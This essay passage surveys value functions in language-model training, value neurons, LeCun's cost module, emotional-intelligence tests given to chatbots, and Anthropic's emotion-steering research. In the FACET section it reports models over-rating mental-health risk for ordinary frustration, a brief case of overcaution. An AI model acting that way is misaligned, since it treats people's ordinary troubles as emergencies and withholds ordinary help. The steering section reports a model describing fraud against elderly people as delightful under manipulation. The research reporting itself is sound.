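Language model training shows how much developers can do without a value function. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A checker usually scores only the final answer, so developers must decide how much credit to give each token.

A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses only the final outcome. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the method compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Every token in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, and every token in a failed one gets −0.25, before some rescaling. A successful attempt may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, and GRPO rewards the mistake as much as the correction.

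An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the final reward from an unfinished attempt. The critic is a value function, but language-model developers use it mostly to stabilise training, and most of the training signal still comes from the final outcome. Other developers train process reward models, which grade the intermediate steps using human labels or another model's judgement. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider these models expensive and often specific to one kind of task.

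Manvi and colleagues also explain why critics have given disappointing results in language models. To estimate the value of an unfinished solution, a critic has to identify what would count as a right answer and predict what the model will do next. It must learn both from a single score at the end of each attempt. The researchers made this easier by giving the critic other attempts at the same problem, together with their scores, so that it can compare the unfinished solution with ones that succeeded or failed. The model that solves the problems never receives this information.

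They did not include the attempt that the critic was evaluating. A critic that is given the outcome of an attempt learns to repeat the final score at every step, so good and bad steps get the same score.

In PPO, a setting called λ (lambda) controls how far training relies on the critic. When λ is close to 1, credit comes almost entirely from the final outcome. When λ is 0, the credit for each step is the change in the critic's estimate:

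credit = V(next state) − V(current state)

This is the same prediction error δ, with no intermediate rewards and no discounting. If the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.6 before a line of algebra and 0.2 after it, that line's δ is −0.4, even if the model recovers later.

The researchers tested the idea on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The percentages below are scores on AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and MATH 500, a set of competition problems.

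| Training method | Main source of credit | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 9.48 | 72.35 |
| GRPO | final outcome | 18.96 | 79.60 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | final outcome | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | critic | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| PPO, critic shown other attempts | final outcome | 16.56 | 79.75 |
| PPO, critic shown other attempts | critic | 29.27 | 84.65 |

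Relying on the ordinary critic was much worse than ignoring it, but relying on the better one gave the best results on both tests. So a value function can greatly speed up learning, but only if its estimates are accurate. The comparison with GRPO somewhat favors the critic, because the critic had already learned from many recorded attempts that GRPO did not use. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of problem, whose answers were either right or wrong.

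AI agents may search, shop or write software over many steps, so their tasks are fairly long compared with mathematics problems. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well an ordinary PPO critic could judge individual actions in such tasks. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions and continued from each one repeatedly to see which led to the best results. Then they checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order. Its rankings were worse for decisions further from the end of the task and close to chance for the earliest ones, even though the critic could still predict the total reward to some extent.

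This weakness matters for the comparison with emotion because Damasio thought somatic markers particularly helped people with distant consequences. Liu and colleagues tried to fix it by training the critic to also predict the probability that the agent would eventually complete the task. An action that raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.6 earns a credit of 0.2. Their system, SCALE, gives this credit less weight when recent predictions have been unreliable, and none when they are no better than always predicting the average success rate.

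On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SCALE succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the best alternative and 68.7% for ordinary PPO. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, SeeUPO, a method with no critic, did slightly better than SCALE on one measure, averaging 50.39% over four attempts against 49.12%. But each round of training took much longer with SeeUPO, which is roughly the trade-off Sutskever described.

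Another way to estimate value is to measure it. Training software can return to a point in the middle of a task, let the agent continue several times and average the results, but every continuation costs computing time. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine this method with a critic and run extra continuations only where they are most likely to correct its errors. The combined estimate is:

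value = (κ × critic's estimate + n × average result of n continuations) ÷ (κ + n)

The critic's estimate counts as much as κ (kappa) continuations, where κ is set to 1. If the critic estimates a 0.8 chance of success and two continuations both fail, the new estimate is (0.8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.27.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires an agent to answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. With it, a 9-billion-parameter model answered 55.4% of 249 new questions correctly, compared with 48.2% after GRPO and 46.6% after VinePPO, a method that estimates value by repeated sampling without a critic. The gain over GRPO was 7.2 points (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 12.1). On a test of legal reasoning, the gain was 4.1 points for the same model but only 2.0 for one three times the size, and the interval for the larger model included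 zero. Better value estimates may therefore help weaker models more, although this is only one comparison.

Overall, the results support Sutskever's expectation that value functions would become useful. They also support his concession, since agents trained without critics often score only a few points lower.

### Value signals inside a trained model

Developers normally use these critics only during training, and the finished model acts without one. The model may still have learned to represent internally how well it is doing.

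Xu and colleagues looked for such a signal by training a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. They then removed the probe's least important inputs. In several models, the probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons, even before the model had started its answer. They call these neurons "value neurons".

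They also identified what they call dopamine neurons. After each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the solution many times to estimate its chance of success, then calculated how much that paragraph had changed the chance. The activity of some neurons tracked this change. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve. In another, activity dropped sharply at a logical error.

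Silencing the top 1% of value neurons in the second layer of a model with 7 billion parameters cut its accuracy on MATH 500 from 75.2% to 37.0%. Silencing them in the fifth layer instead cut it to 1.2%. Silencing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Silencing value neurons in the second layer affected factual recall much less. The score rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

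The experiment resembles an artificial version of the brain lesions Damasio studied, but it had nearly the opposite effect. Elliot could still reason but not choose, whereas the model's reasoning got worse even though it could still recall facts. If the neurons do carry value, the model depends on it to solve problems as well as to choose between finished options. This is closer to pjeby's idea that a thinker needs some notion of "useful" to come up with useful ideas.

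Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The neurons they selected may overlap with ones that are unusually active in general, so silencing them could cause damage that has little to do with value. The signal is also narrower than a preference, because it reflects the chance that an answer is right and so resembles confidence more than wanting.

### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave valuation a much larger role in a design for autonomous machines. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that measures its own "discomfort" as a single number and acts to keep it low. The agent chooses what to do as follows:

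1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module calculates the discomfort of the predicted states.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to reduce the total, carries out the first action and starts again.

The discomfort is the sum of the cost module's two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad the current state is. LeCun compares it to pain, pleasure and hunger. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost from stored memories of past states and what followed them. It is a value function with the sign reversed, since a low expected cost is the same as a high value.

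This closely resembles Damasio's account of someone considering a business deal, in which a marker tags the imagined outcome. LeCun replaces the marker with a number that requires no bodily state. The agent can also use the number to improve a plan, by calculating how a small change in its actions would alter the predicted cost.

LeCun suggests a broad range of possible built-in drives. One could reward a legged robot for standing up, to motivate it to walk. Others could reward full energy supplies, much as Keramati and Gutkin's need-based formula does, or new situations, to encourage curiosity. Another could reward the agent for perceiving joy in nearby people, to encourage empathy. That drive looks much harder to build, because joy is harder to measure than battery charge.

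Sutskever's concession that a system can manage without a value function is compatible with LeCun's design, even though LeCun's agent could not choose anything without its cost module. That module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost determines what counts as good or bad for the agent, as the grader's score does for a language model in training. Hume's argument implies that every agent needs something of this kind. The critic only predicts the intrinsic cost, and Sutskever's concession applies only to this prediction.

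LeCun's paper proposes a design but reports no experiment showing that the whole design works. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists the critic's training among the details still to be settled. The design does show that an AI researcher can describe drives and discomfort as engineering components without making any claim about feeling.

### What a single number leaves out

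Even a perfect value function would not do everything emotion does for people. Fear and anger can be equally unpleasant, but a frightened person tends to flee and an angry one to confront somebody. An estimate of −64 is enough to make a program avoid deck B, but it does not distinguish between a threat to escape, an insult to answer and a mistake to apologise for.

Emotion also prepares the body to act. Fear speeds up the heart and tenses the muscles before a person decides what to do, so they can run or fight at once. By contrast, a value function's ranking of options has no effect until the agent consults it.

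Emotion can change how people rank their options. Food is worth more to a hungry person, and a joke that was funny an hour ago may be irritating at a funeral. Sutskever's remark that emotions adjust the human value function fits these cases better than his earlier agreement that they are a value function. Keramati and Gutkin's formula adjusts value for bodily needs, but social situations would require many more adjustments.

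Engineers have already found that a single number may not be enough, even for training. When Liu and colleagues removed the prediction of success from SCALE, its average score on AppWorld fell from 49.12% to 39.91%. Removing the ordinary estimate of reward instead lowered it to 20.18%, and removing the adjustment for how reliable the predictions were lowered it to 45.83%.

Value functions may differ most from emotions in that they don't direct attention. The card-playing program uses its estimates only when deciding whether to draw a card, and nothing in its update rule could interrupt the game for an emergency such as a fire. Simon thought that emotion provided this kind of interruption. LeCun also separates control of attention from the cost module, assigning it to the configurator, which directs perception and can change what the cost module measures. Meta AI also lists the configurator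 among the parts that nobody had yet worked out how to build and train.

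## Emotional intelligence tests in people and in AI systems

Value functions correspond to emotion as valuation, but emotional intelligence can also mean skill with feelings. Psychologists have tested people for this skill since the 1990s, and researchers now give some of the same tests to language models. The scores are good evidence about whether AI systems lack this skill, but much weaker evidence about whether a system needs it to be generally intelligent.

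### The four-branch model

In 1990 the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed that people differ in how well they reason about emotions, much as they differ in how well they reason about numbers or shapes. By 1997 they had divided this ability into four branches. Psychologists call their theory the ability model, because it treats questions about emotion as problems with better and worse answers. With David Caruso, they turned it into the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, describe a revised version, which includes these kinds of question:

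| Branch | What it covers | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Recognising emotions in faces, posture and other signals | Watch a short video and name the emotion on the person's face |
| Using | Relating emotions to bodily sensations, energy levels and kinds of work | Pick the task that someone in a certain mood will do well |
| Understanding | Knowing how emotions combine and change | Choose the emotions that together make up a more complex one |
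| Managing | Guiding emotions in oneself and others | Read a story and choose the response most likely to achieve a certain emotional result |

The "using" branch comes closest to Damasio's idea that emotion helps people think, but it has the weakest statistical support. In several analyses of the original test, scores on this branch did not form a separate ability, and many researchers now work with only three branches. Mayer and colleagues have kept it but renamed it "Connecting Emotions". Even in this branch, the questions test what people know about moods in general, not whether their own moods help them think.

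Other psychologists use questionnaires in which people rate their own emotional skills. These ratings are closer to a measure of personality. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) pooled 142 data sets covering 36,268 people and found a correlation of .85 between self-rated emotional intelligence and a general factor of personality. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together, and 0 that they were unrelated. For ability tests, the correlation with this factor was only .28.

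### Who decides the right answer

Test designers have tried several ways to decide which answers about feelings are correct, because this is less obvious than in arithmetic, where the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Consensus scoring treats the most popular answer as the best one. This works badly for questions most people get wrong. Few people can spot a fake smile, for example, so someone who can will lose points for disagreeing with the majority.

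For the original MSCEIT, Mayer and his co-authors recommended using a panel of experts instead. If 60% of the experts chose an option, a test-taker who chose it got 0.60 of a point. In *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (2014), Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues found that, for most questions, the people most likely to choose the "most correct" answer were not those with the most emotional ability.

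A test's answer key can also come from a theory. In one question from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The key is based on appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a particular way of judging a situation. Relief fits best because something bad has gone away. But the key's accuracy depends on the theory's, and psychologists disagree about theories of emotion.

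For the MSCEIT 2, eight psychologists who had published research on emotion read a manual on each branch and scored every possible answer. They discussed their disagreements and discarded questions that had no clear answer. This is probably the most careful method so far, but the best answer can still depend on the person. Talking through a quarrel is usually good advice, but someone who handles such conversations badly may do better to avoid them.

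The older methods may favour language models. A system trained to predict what people write should be good at guessing the majority's answer, and its training text probably includes the theories behind some of the answer keys.

### Emotional ability and the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, called g, which accounts for part of a person's score on every test.

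The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which guides much research on human intelligence, puts general intelligence (g) at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as verbal, mathematical and visual-spatial reasoning. In 2014 MacCann and colleagues compared several statistical models of test scores and proposed adding emotional intelligence to these broad abilities. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren replicated the result with different tests and 830 people in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*.

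The strength of the link depends on what researchers measure. Mayer and colleagues put the correlation between emotional intelligence as a whole and other broad abilities at around .60, after correcting for measurement error. A meta-analysis of 352 results from 15,333 people compared each branch of emotional intelligence separately with a combination of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary). Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common.

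| Branch | Correlation with fluid and crystallised intelligence | Shared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | .43 | 18% |
| Managing | .20 | 4% |
| Perceiving | .20 | 4% |
| Using | .19 | 4% |

Understanding may stand out because its questions test whether people know the words for subtly different emotions. In a study of 188 students, *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* also found that emotional abilities were most closely related to general knowledge and vocabulary, with emotion regulation the least related. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, which analyses a test from Geneva, found that skill at regulating one's own emotions was independent of general ability. A person's IQ therefore gives some idea of how well they understand emotions, but very little idea of how well they regulate their own.

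### Doubts about the concept

Critics have long disputed whether emotional intelligence is an intelligence. According to *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place*, they mainly ask whether emotions are logical processes and whether questions about emotion can have objectively correct answers. *Overemphasized “g”* takes a middle position. It argues that the statistical case for a broad emotional ability is almost good enough, but that psychologists should first resolve the problems with consensus scoring.

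It is also unclear whether the tests predict anything that IQ and personality tests do not. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance*, a meta-analysis, found that scores on ability tests and two kinds of questionnaire had correlations of .24 to .30 with job performance. But the questionnaires added more than the ability tests to what IQ and personality already predicted. This is a difficulty for the ability model because the questionnaires are less like intelligence tests than the ability tests are.

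An earlier estimate put the correlation between scores on self-report emotional intelligence questionnaires and job performance as high as .47. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* describes such results as problematic, partly because so little evidence supported them.

Higher scores on ability tests predict better performance in jobs that involve managing feelings, such as customer service, but people with higher scores tend to perform worse in jobs that require little of this. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional intelligence helps with almost everything, although some minimum level, which nearly all workers meet, might still be necessary.

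### Why a correlation does not show a requirement

Even a strong correlation between emotional ability and g would not show that one requires the other. Suppose that a person's scores on two tests depend on g and on skills specific to each test:

reasoning score = 0.7 × g + 0.71 × (skills specific to reasoning)

emotional score = 0.6 × g + 0.8 × (skills specific to emotion)

If g and the two sets of specific skills are unrelated, and all are on the same standard scale, the correlation between the scores is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, almost exactly the meta-analysis's figure for understanding emotions. Yet a person could lose every skill specific to emotion and keep the same reasoning score, because those skills do not appear in the first formula.

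Some psychologists think that g emerges as separate abilities strengthen one another over time, rather than being a single cause. For example, a child who is good at reading a teacher's mood might learn more in class and so acquire a larger vocabulary. If this theory is right, emotional skill helps produce general intelligence in humans. But it does so by affecting how children learn, whereas a language model acquires its vocabulary from text.

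A correlation of zero also would not settle whether general intelligence requires emotional ability, because correlations measure only how differences between people are related. People cannot think without a working heart, but everyone who takes an intelligence test has one, so small differences between hearts need not be related to scores. Emotional ability could likewise be essential up to a level that almost everyone reaches. Better evidence would come from a generally capable but emotionally inept system, or from repeated failures to build one.

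### Six language models and five tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five ability tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The researchers compared the results with average human scores from the tests' original validation studies.

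| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Works out what someone is likely to feel, or why | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Chooses the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo, regulation | Chooses two thoughts to have in a stressful situation at work | 86% | 56% |
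| GECo, management | Chooses how to respond to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |
| Average | | 81% | 56% |

ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, with averages of 84%, and even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

In one question the models answered from the management test, a colleague you like tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. He starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You could listen until he is calmer and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and have coffee with him. You could also tell him that the meeting is too important to miss, bring him along to plan the handover with your supervisor, or cancel the meeting and start discussing the projects with him at once.

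Each option is a way of handling conflict, such as compromise or avoidance, and the right one for each situation is based on a theory of conflict management. Each approach is correct in four of the 20 questions, so a model can't do well just by choosing whatever sounds kindest.

The human average of 56% probably understates people's ability. The comparison groups for four of the five tests came from universities, and most of their members were students. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. These adults scored 69% on the short version of the STEM, while the Australian students had scored 52% on the full version. The models scored 78% on the full version, which is 9 points above the adults' score and 26 points above the students'.

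Two of the tests also ask people what they would think or do, which may differ from what they know to be best. In the regulation test, two of the four thoughts are helpful and each is worth half a point, so choosing at random would average 50%. People scored only 56%. Most of them presumably know that dwelling on a boss's unfairness does little good, but an honest person may admit to doing it, while a language model has no comparable habit to admit to. On the other three tests, which ask for the best answer, the models averaged about 80% and people about 60%, so this problem does not explain the whole gap.

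Memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation for the models' scores. The models may have already seen the questions in the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends, since anyone can download the full lists, but they scored highest on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright.

In the second part of the study, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the right answers to the questions it had missed, then had it write new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. People found the new tests about as difficult as the originals, with average scores of 63% and 62%. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely match any original. Difficulty differed more on some individual tests. People scored 93% on the new STEM, which was far too easy, and 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at .46, so the new tests measured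 something similar. ChatGPT-4 had evidently learned enough about emotional situations to invent them, though its questions still needed checking.

These results undermine the claim that AI systems lack emotional intelligence, if the term means the knowledge that ability tests measure. They show much less about behaviour, because a person or model that can identify a sensible response in a test may not give it in practice. Elliot, for example, did well on tests of social knowledge but managed his own life badly.

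### FACET: answering questions and holding conversations

Some researchers have tried to test knowledge and behaviour together. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, devised a test called FACET, with 480 items in both Chinese and English. Experts agreed on the right answers to 300 of them. These items require a model to identify an emotion from a list of 62, choose a suitable response to a social problem, or judge how serious a mental-health crisis is. In the other 180, the model has to reply to someone who describes an upsetting experience.

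Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025. They had a judge compare pairs of replies and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 91% chance of winning.

| Model | Correct answers, Chinese | Correct answers, English | Conversation rating, Chinese | Conversation rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
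| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1,088 | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 53.4% | 994 | 1,079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 975 | 1,089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 1,054 | 1,164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1,252 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1,214 | 1,263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 39.8% | 996 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 43.7% | 997 | 1,150 |

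GPT-5 had the second-best score on the questions in both languages, but its conversation rating was the lowest of the nine models in Chinese and the second lowest in English. Kimi K2 was mediocre on the questions but had the best rating in English conversation. Across all nine models, the correlation between correct answers and conversation ratings was −.25 in Chinese and −.08 in English. These results show no sign of a positive link, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

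One conversation suggests why GPT-5 did poorly. A woman had taken the day off to prepare a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply mentioned that contrast, which made the evening so painful. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of possible solutions.

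This looks more like a difference in style than a failure to understand. GPT-5 was rated very low for matching the user's tone and sounding natural, but second highest of the nine for helping English-speaking users cope with their emotions, which includes giving practical advice. The scoring rules also put long replies at a disadvantage. In English, a reply of more than about 300 words had to be clearly better than a shorter one to win. Some users might prefer GPT-5's list, and developers could probably make its replies warmer without teaching it anything new about emotions. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback encourages formulaic sympathy, but they did not compare training methods in their experiment.

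The conversation ratings also come from a single AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the nine models in the competition. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidates' judgements with those of professional counsellors. It showed no obvious bias towards its own replies, which came third in Chinese and seventh in English. However, the ratings do not measure how people in distress would have reacted to the replies.

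Some of the detailed results also fit the ratings poorly. Based on the overall ratings in Chinese, GPT-5 should have won about 8% of its comparisons with Doubao, but it won 35%, leaving out draws. In English, it should have won 32% but won 9%. Each overall rating is an average over five qualities, which may explain part of the mismatch. The exact order of the models is therefore less trustworthy than the general finding that good test scores do not guarantee good conversation.

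### Feelings that people hide

All nine models identified hidden emotions less accurately than openly expressed ones. In one example, Mary discovers that her husband has been deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only clearing space on his phone. She remarks that the two of them seem to be enjoying their chat and asks whether he would like her to leave them to it. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger, although her words are a polite offer.

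| Best score among the nine models | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed emotions | 67.3% | 60.3% |
| Hidden emotions | 57.6% | 38.3% |

In another scenario, a senior employee dismissed a younger colleague's proposal as immature, and the younger man asked whether he had any specific suggestions. Most models described the younger man as aggrieved, while the experts said he felt aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues found that models repeatedly made this mistake, labeling restrained resistance as hurt.

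The results include no human scores, so they don't show whether models are worse than people at this. The scoring is also strict, because a model must pick the same label as the experts from 62 possibilities, and many people would probably struggle to choose between grievance and dissatisfaction. The low English scores may partly reflect the test's design, since the researchers selected the list of emotions for its relevance to Chinese. They did check that the translations preserved the meaning and emotional intensity of each scenario.

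FACET's social questions also raise the old problem of who decides the right answer. In one, you are the best man and have seen the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. You do not know what he and the bride have agreed about their relationship. The day before the wedding, she asks whether you noticed anything unusual. The experts' answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Many sensible people would instead choose the option of suggesting that she talk to the groom. A model that chooses this option loses the point, but the choice is hardly evidence that it lacks emotional intelligence.

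When rating the seriousness of a crisis, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level of risk in 77% of the Chinese cases and 72% of the English ones, while GLM-4.5 did so in only 34% of the Chinese cases. Most models tended to overestimate the danger. Several gave a raised risk rating to someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. Developers may prefer this to missing a real emergency, but a counselling service that treated ordinary frustration as a crisis would not be much use.

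### Why empathy questionnaires reveal little about a model

The empathy questionnaires psychologists use with people are probably less informative when given to a model. One question might be how often the test-taker feels upset when a friend is upset. Even people's answers have limited value, because some people misjudge themselves or want to look good. But a person can at least draw on years of friendships, and others who know the person can confirm or dispute the answer.

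A language model usually has no such history. It has learned from text how kind people describe themselves, and developers may have trained it to sound considerate or to deny having feelings. Its answer can also change with its instructions. Schlegel and colleagues cite research by Milička and co-workers in which models played down their cognitive abilities to suit a character they were simulating. A model could presumably fill in an empathy questionnaire as a saint in one conversation and as a cynic in the next. The scores would differ because of the role, and neither would show how the model treats an upset user.

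Ability tests avoid part of this problem because a model cannot score well just by describing itself favourably. They cannot show what happens inside the model when it answers, so researchers have to study that by examining its internal activity.

### Empathy in real exchanges

Replies to real people are better evidence than questionnaires. In a 2023 study by Ayers and co-workers, which Schlegel and colleagues describe, evaluators compared answers to medical questions that patients had posted on an online forum. They rated the answers from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, as significantly better and more empathetic than those from physicians.

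This result is important because the questions came from real patients and the AI was compared with trained professionals. But doctors answering strangers online may have little time to be warm, and they might do much better in a consulting room. Ratings of single replies also can't measure whether patients felt better or followed the advice.

Schlegel and colleagues think consistency may be one of AI's main advantages, because a model can apply its knowledge of emotions in every interaction. A person who knows how to comfort someone may be too tired or busy to do it, and people sometimes misread a partner's feelings because the truth would be unwelcome. Schlegel and colleagues may be too optimistic, since GPT-5 showed a great deal of knowledge about emotions in the FACET study but still often sounded mechanical. Even so, a model that is available at any hour could be better than the help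 many people can get, even if it is no better than the kindest human.

Psychologists also distinguish between cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. The tests measure only cognitive empathy. Some researchers argue that AI can never convey the essence of human empathy. Schlegel and colleagues argue that a chatbot can help users feel heard whether or not it feels anything itself. If they are right, much of the work people associate with empathy does not require feeling emotion. But if users value a reply less once they know the chatbot felt nothing, machines could lack something people want from friends and therapists, even when the reply is well worded.

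### Skills that may still fall short

Neither the five tests in the Schlegel study nor FACET measures how well a model perceives emotion in a face or a voice. Schlegel and colleagues left out the part of the Geneva test that covers this skill. Humans are not clearly better at it, though. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 review reporting that automatic systems had already matched human accuracy at recognising emotion from video, audio and text, even in natural recordings. However, naming the emotion in a recording is easier than noticing it during a conversation and responding at the right moment.

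Long relationships may be harder for AI systems than test questions, which contain all the relevant information in a few sentences. A good friend remembers that someone hates being comforted in public, or that a cheerful message from them on a certain date probably hides sadness. Schlegel and colleagues point out that much of the research relies on single prompts, so it cannot show how well a model would combine what it has learned about a person over a longer conversation.

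Cultural knowledge is another possible weakness. The designers of the five tests worked in Australia and Switzerland, and an answer that is correct there may be wrong elsewhere. In FACET, Doubao ranked first in Chinese conversation but fifth in English, while GLM-4.5 ranked fifth in Chinese and third in English. Humans have the same limitation, as few people could comfort a stranger equally well in two languages.

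None of these studies identifies an emotional skill at which the best models are clearly worse than an average person. The most plausible candidates are recognising concealed feelings, sounding natural and understanding someone over a long period, but a firm conclusion would require human scores on the same tasks.

Someone who thinks general intelligence requires emotional skill could accept all of this, because the models that score best on emotional questions are also broadly capable. They are not examples of general ability without emotional knowledge. But developers produced that knowledge largely by training models on text, without first building anything like Damasio's bodily signals. Even if emotional skill is necessary, it need not be a separate problem that engineers can work on only after solving everything else.

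## Emotion representations inside language models

The claim that AI systems lack emotion is hard to test from what language models write, because a model can write "I'm frustrated" simply because people often do. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the most capable models. They found activity that corresponds to emotions and showed that changing it changes what the model does. They call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of emotional humans and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, a term that does not imply that the model feels anything.

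### From stories to directions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding".
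2. For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. The stories could not use the word or its synonyms, so a nervous character had to pace or wipe sweaty palms.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
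4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common, such as being short fiction. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionless dialogues.
5. They added the remaining direction to the model's activity while it did something else, and observed what changed. Researchers call this steering.

In simplified form:

direction = average activity for one emotion − average activity for all emotions

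steered activity = normal activity + strength × typical size of activity × direction (scaled to length 1)

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) in stories about desperation and (5, 1) across all the stories. The direction for "desperate" would be (0, 2), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. If the typical size of the activity were 6, steering at a strength of 0.5 would add 3 to the second number and leave the first unchanged.

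The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels while the rest of the message stayed the same.

### Why adding a direction shows cause

The researchers then tested whether these directions affect the model's preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in every possible pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

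They also measured how strongly each emotion direction was activated while the model read about each activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction at −0.74. So the model tended to prefer activities that activated "blissful" and avoid those that activated "hostile".

These correlations do not show that the directions influenced any choice. A description of fraud may activate the "hostile" direction because stories about crime often involve hostility, while the model may avoid fraud because its developers trained it to. The direction would then predict the model's choices without affecting them, much as a player's sweating in the Iowa gambling task might accompany a choice of deck without guiding it.

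To test whether the directions affect the ratings, Sofroniew and colleagues split the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion direction only while the model read about activities in one group. The descriptions stayed the same, so any systematic change in the ratings had to come from the added direction. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an unsteered rival would win about 77% after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

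This is good evidence of causation, but some of the 212 points may come from the model misunderstanding the option rather than liking it more. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model while asking it to describe defrauding elderly people. Steering with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 made it describe the fraud as delightful. At 0.5, the strength they used in the preference experiment, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and seemed to have lost track of the fraud.

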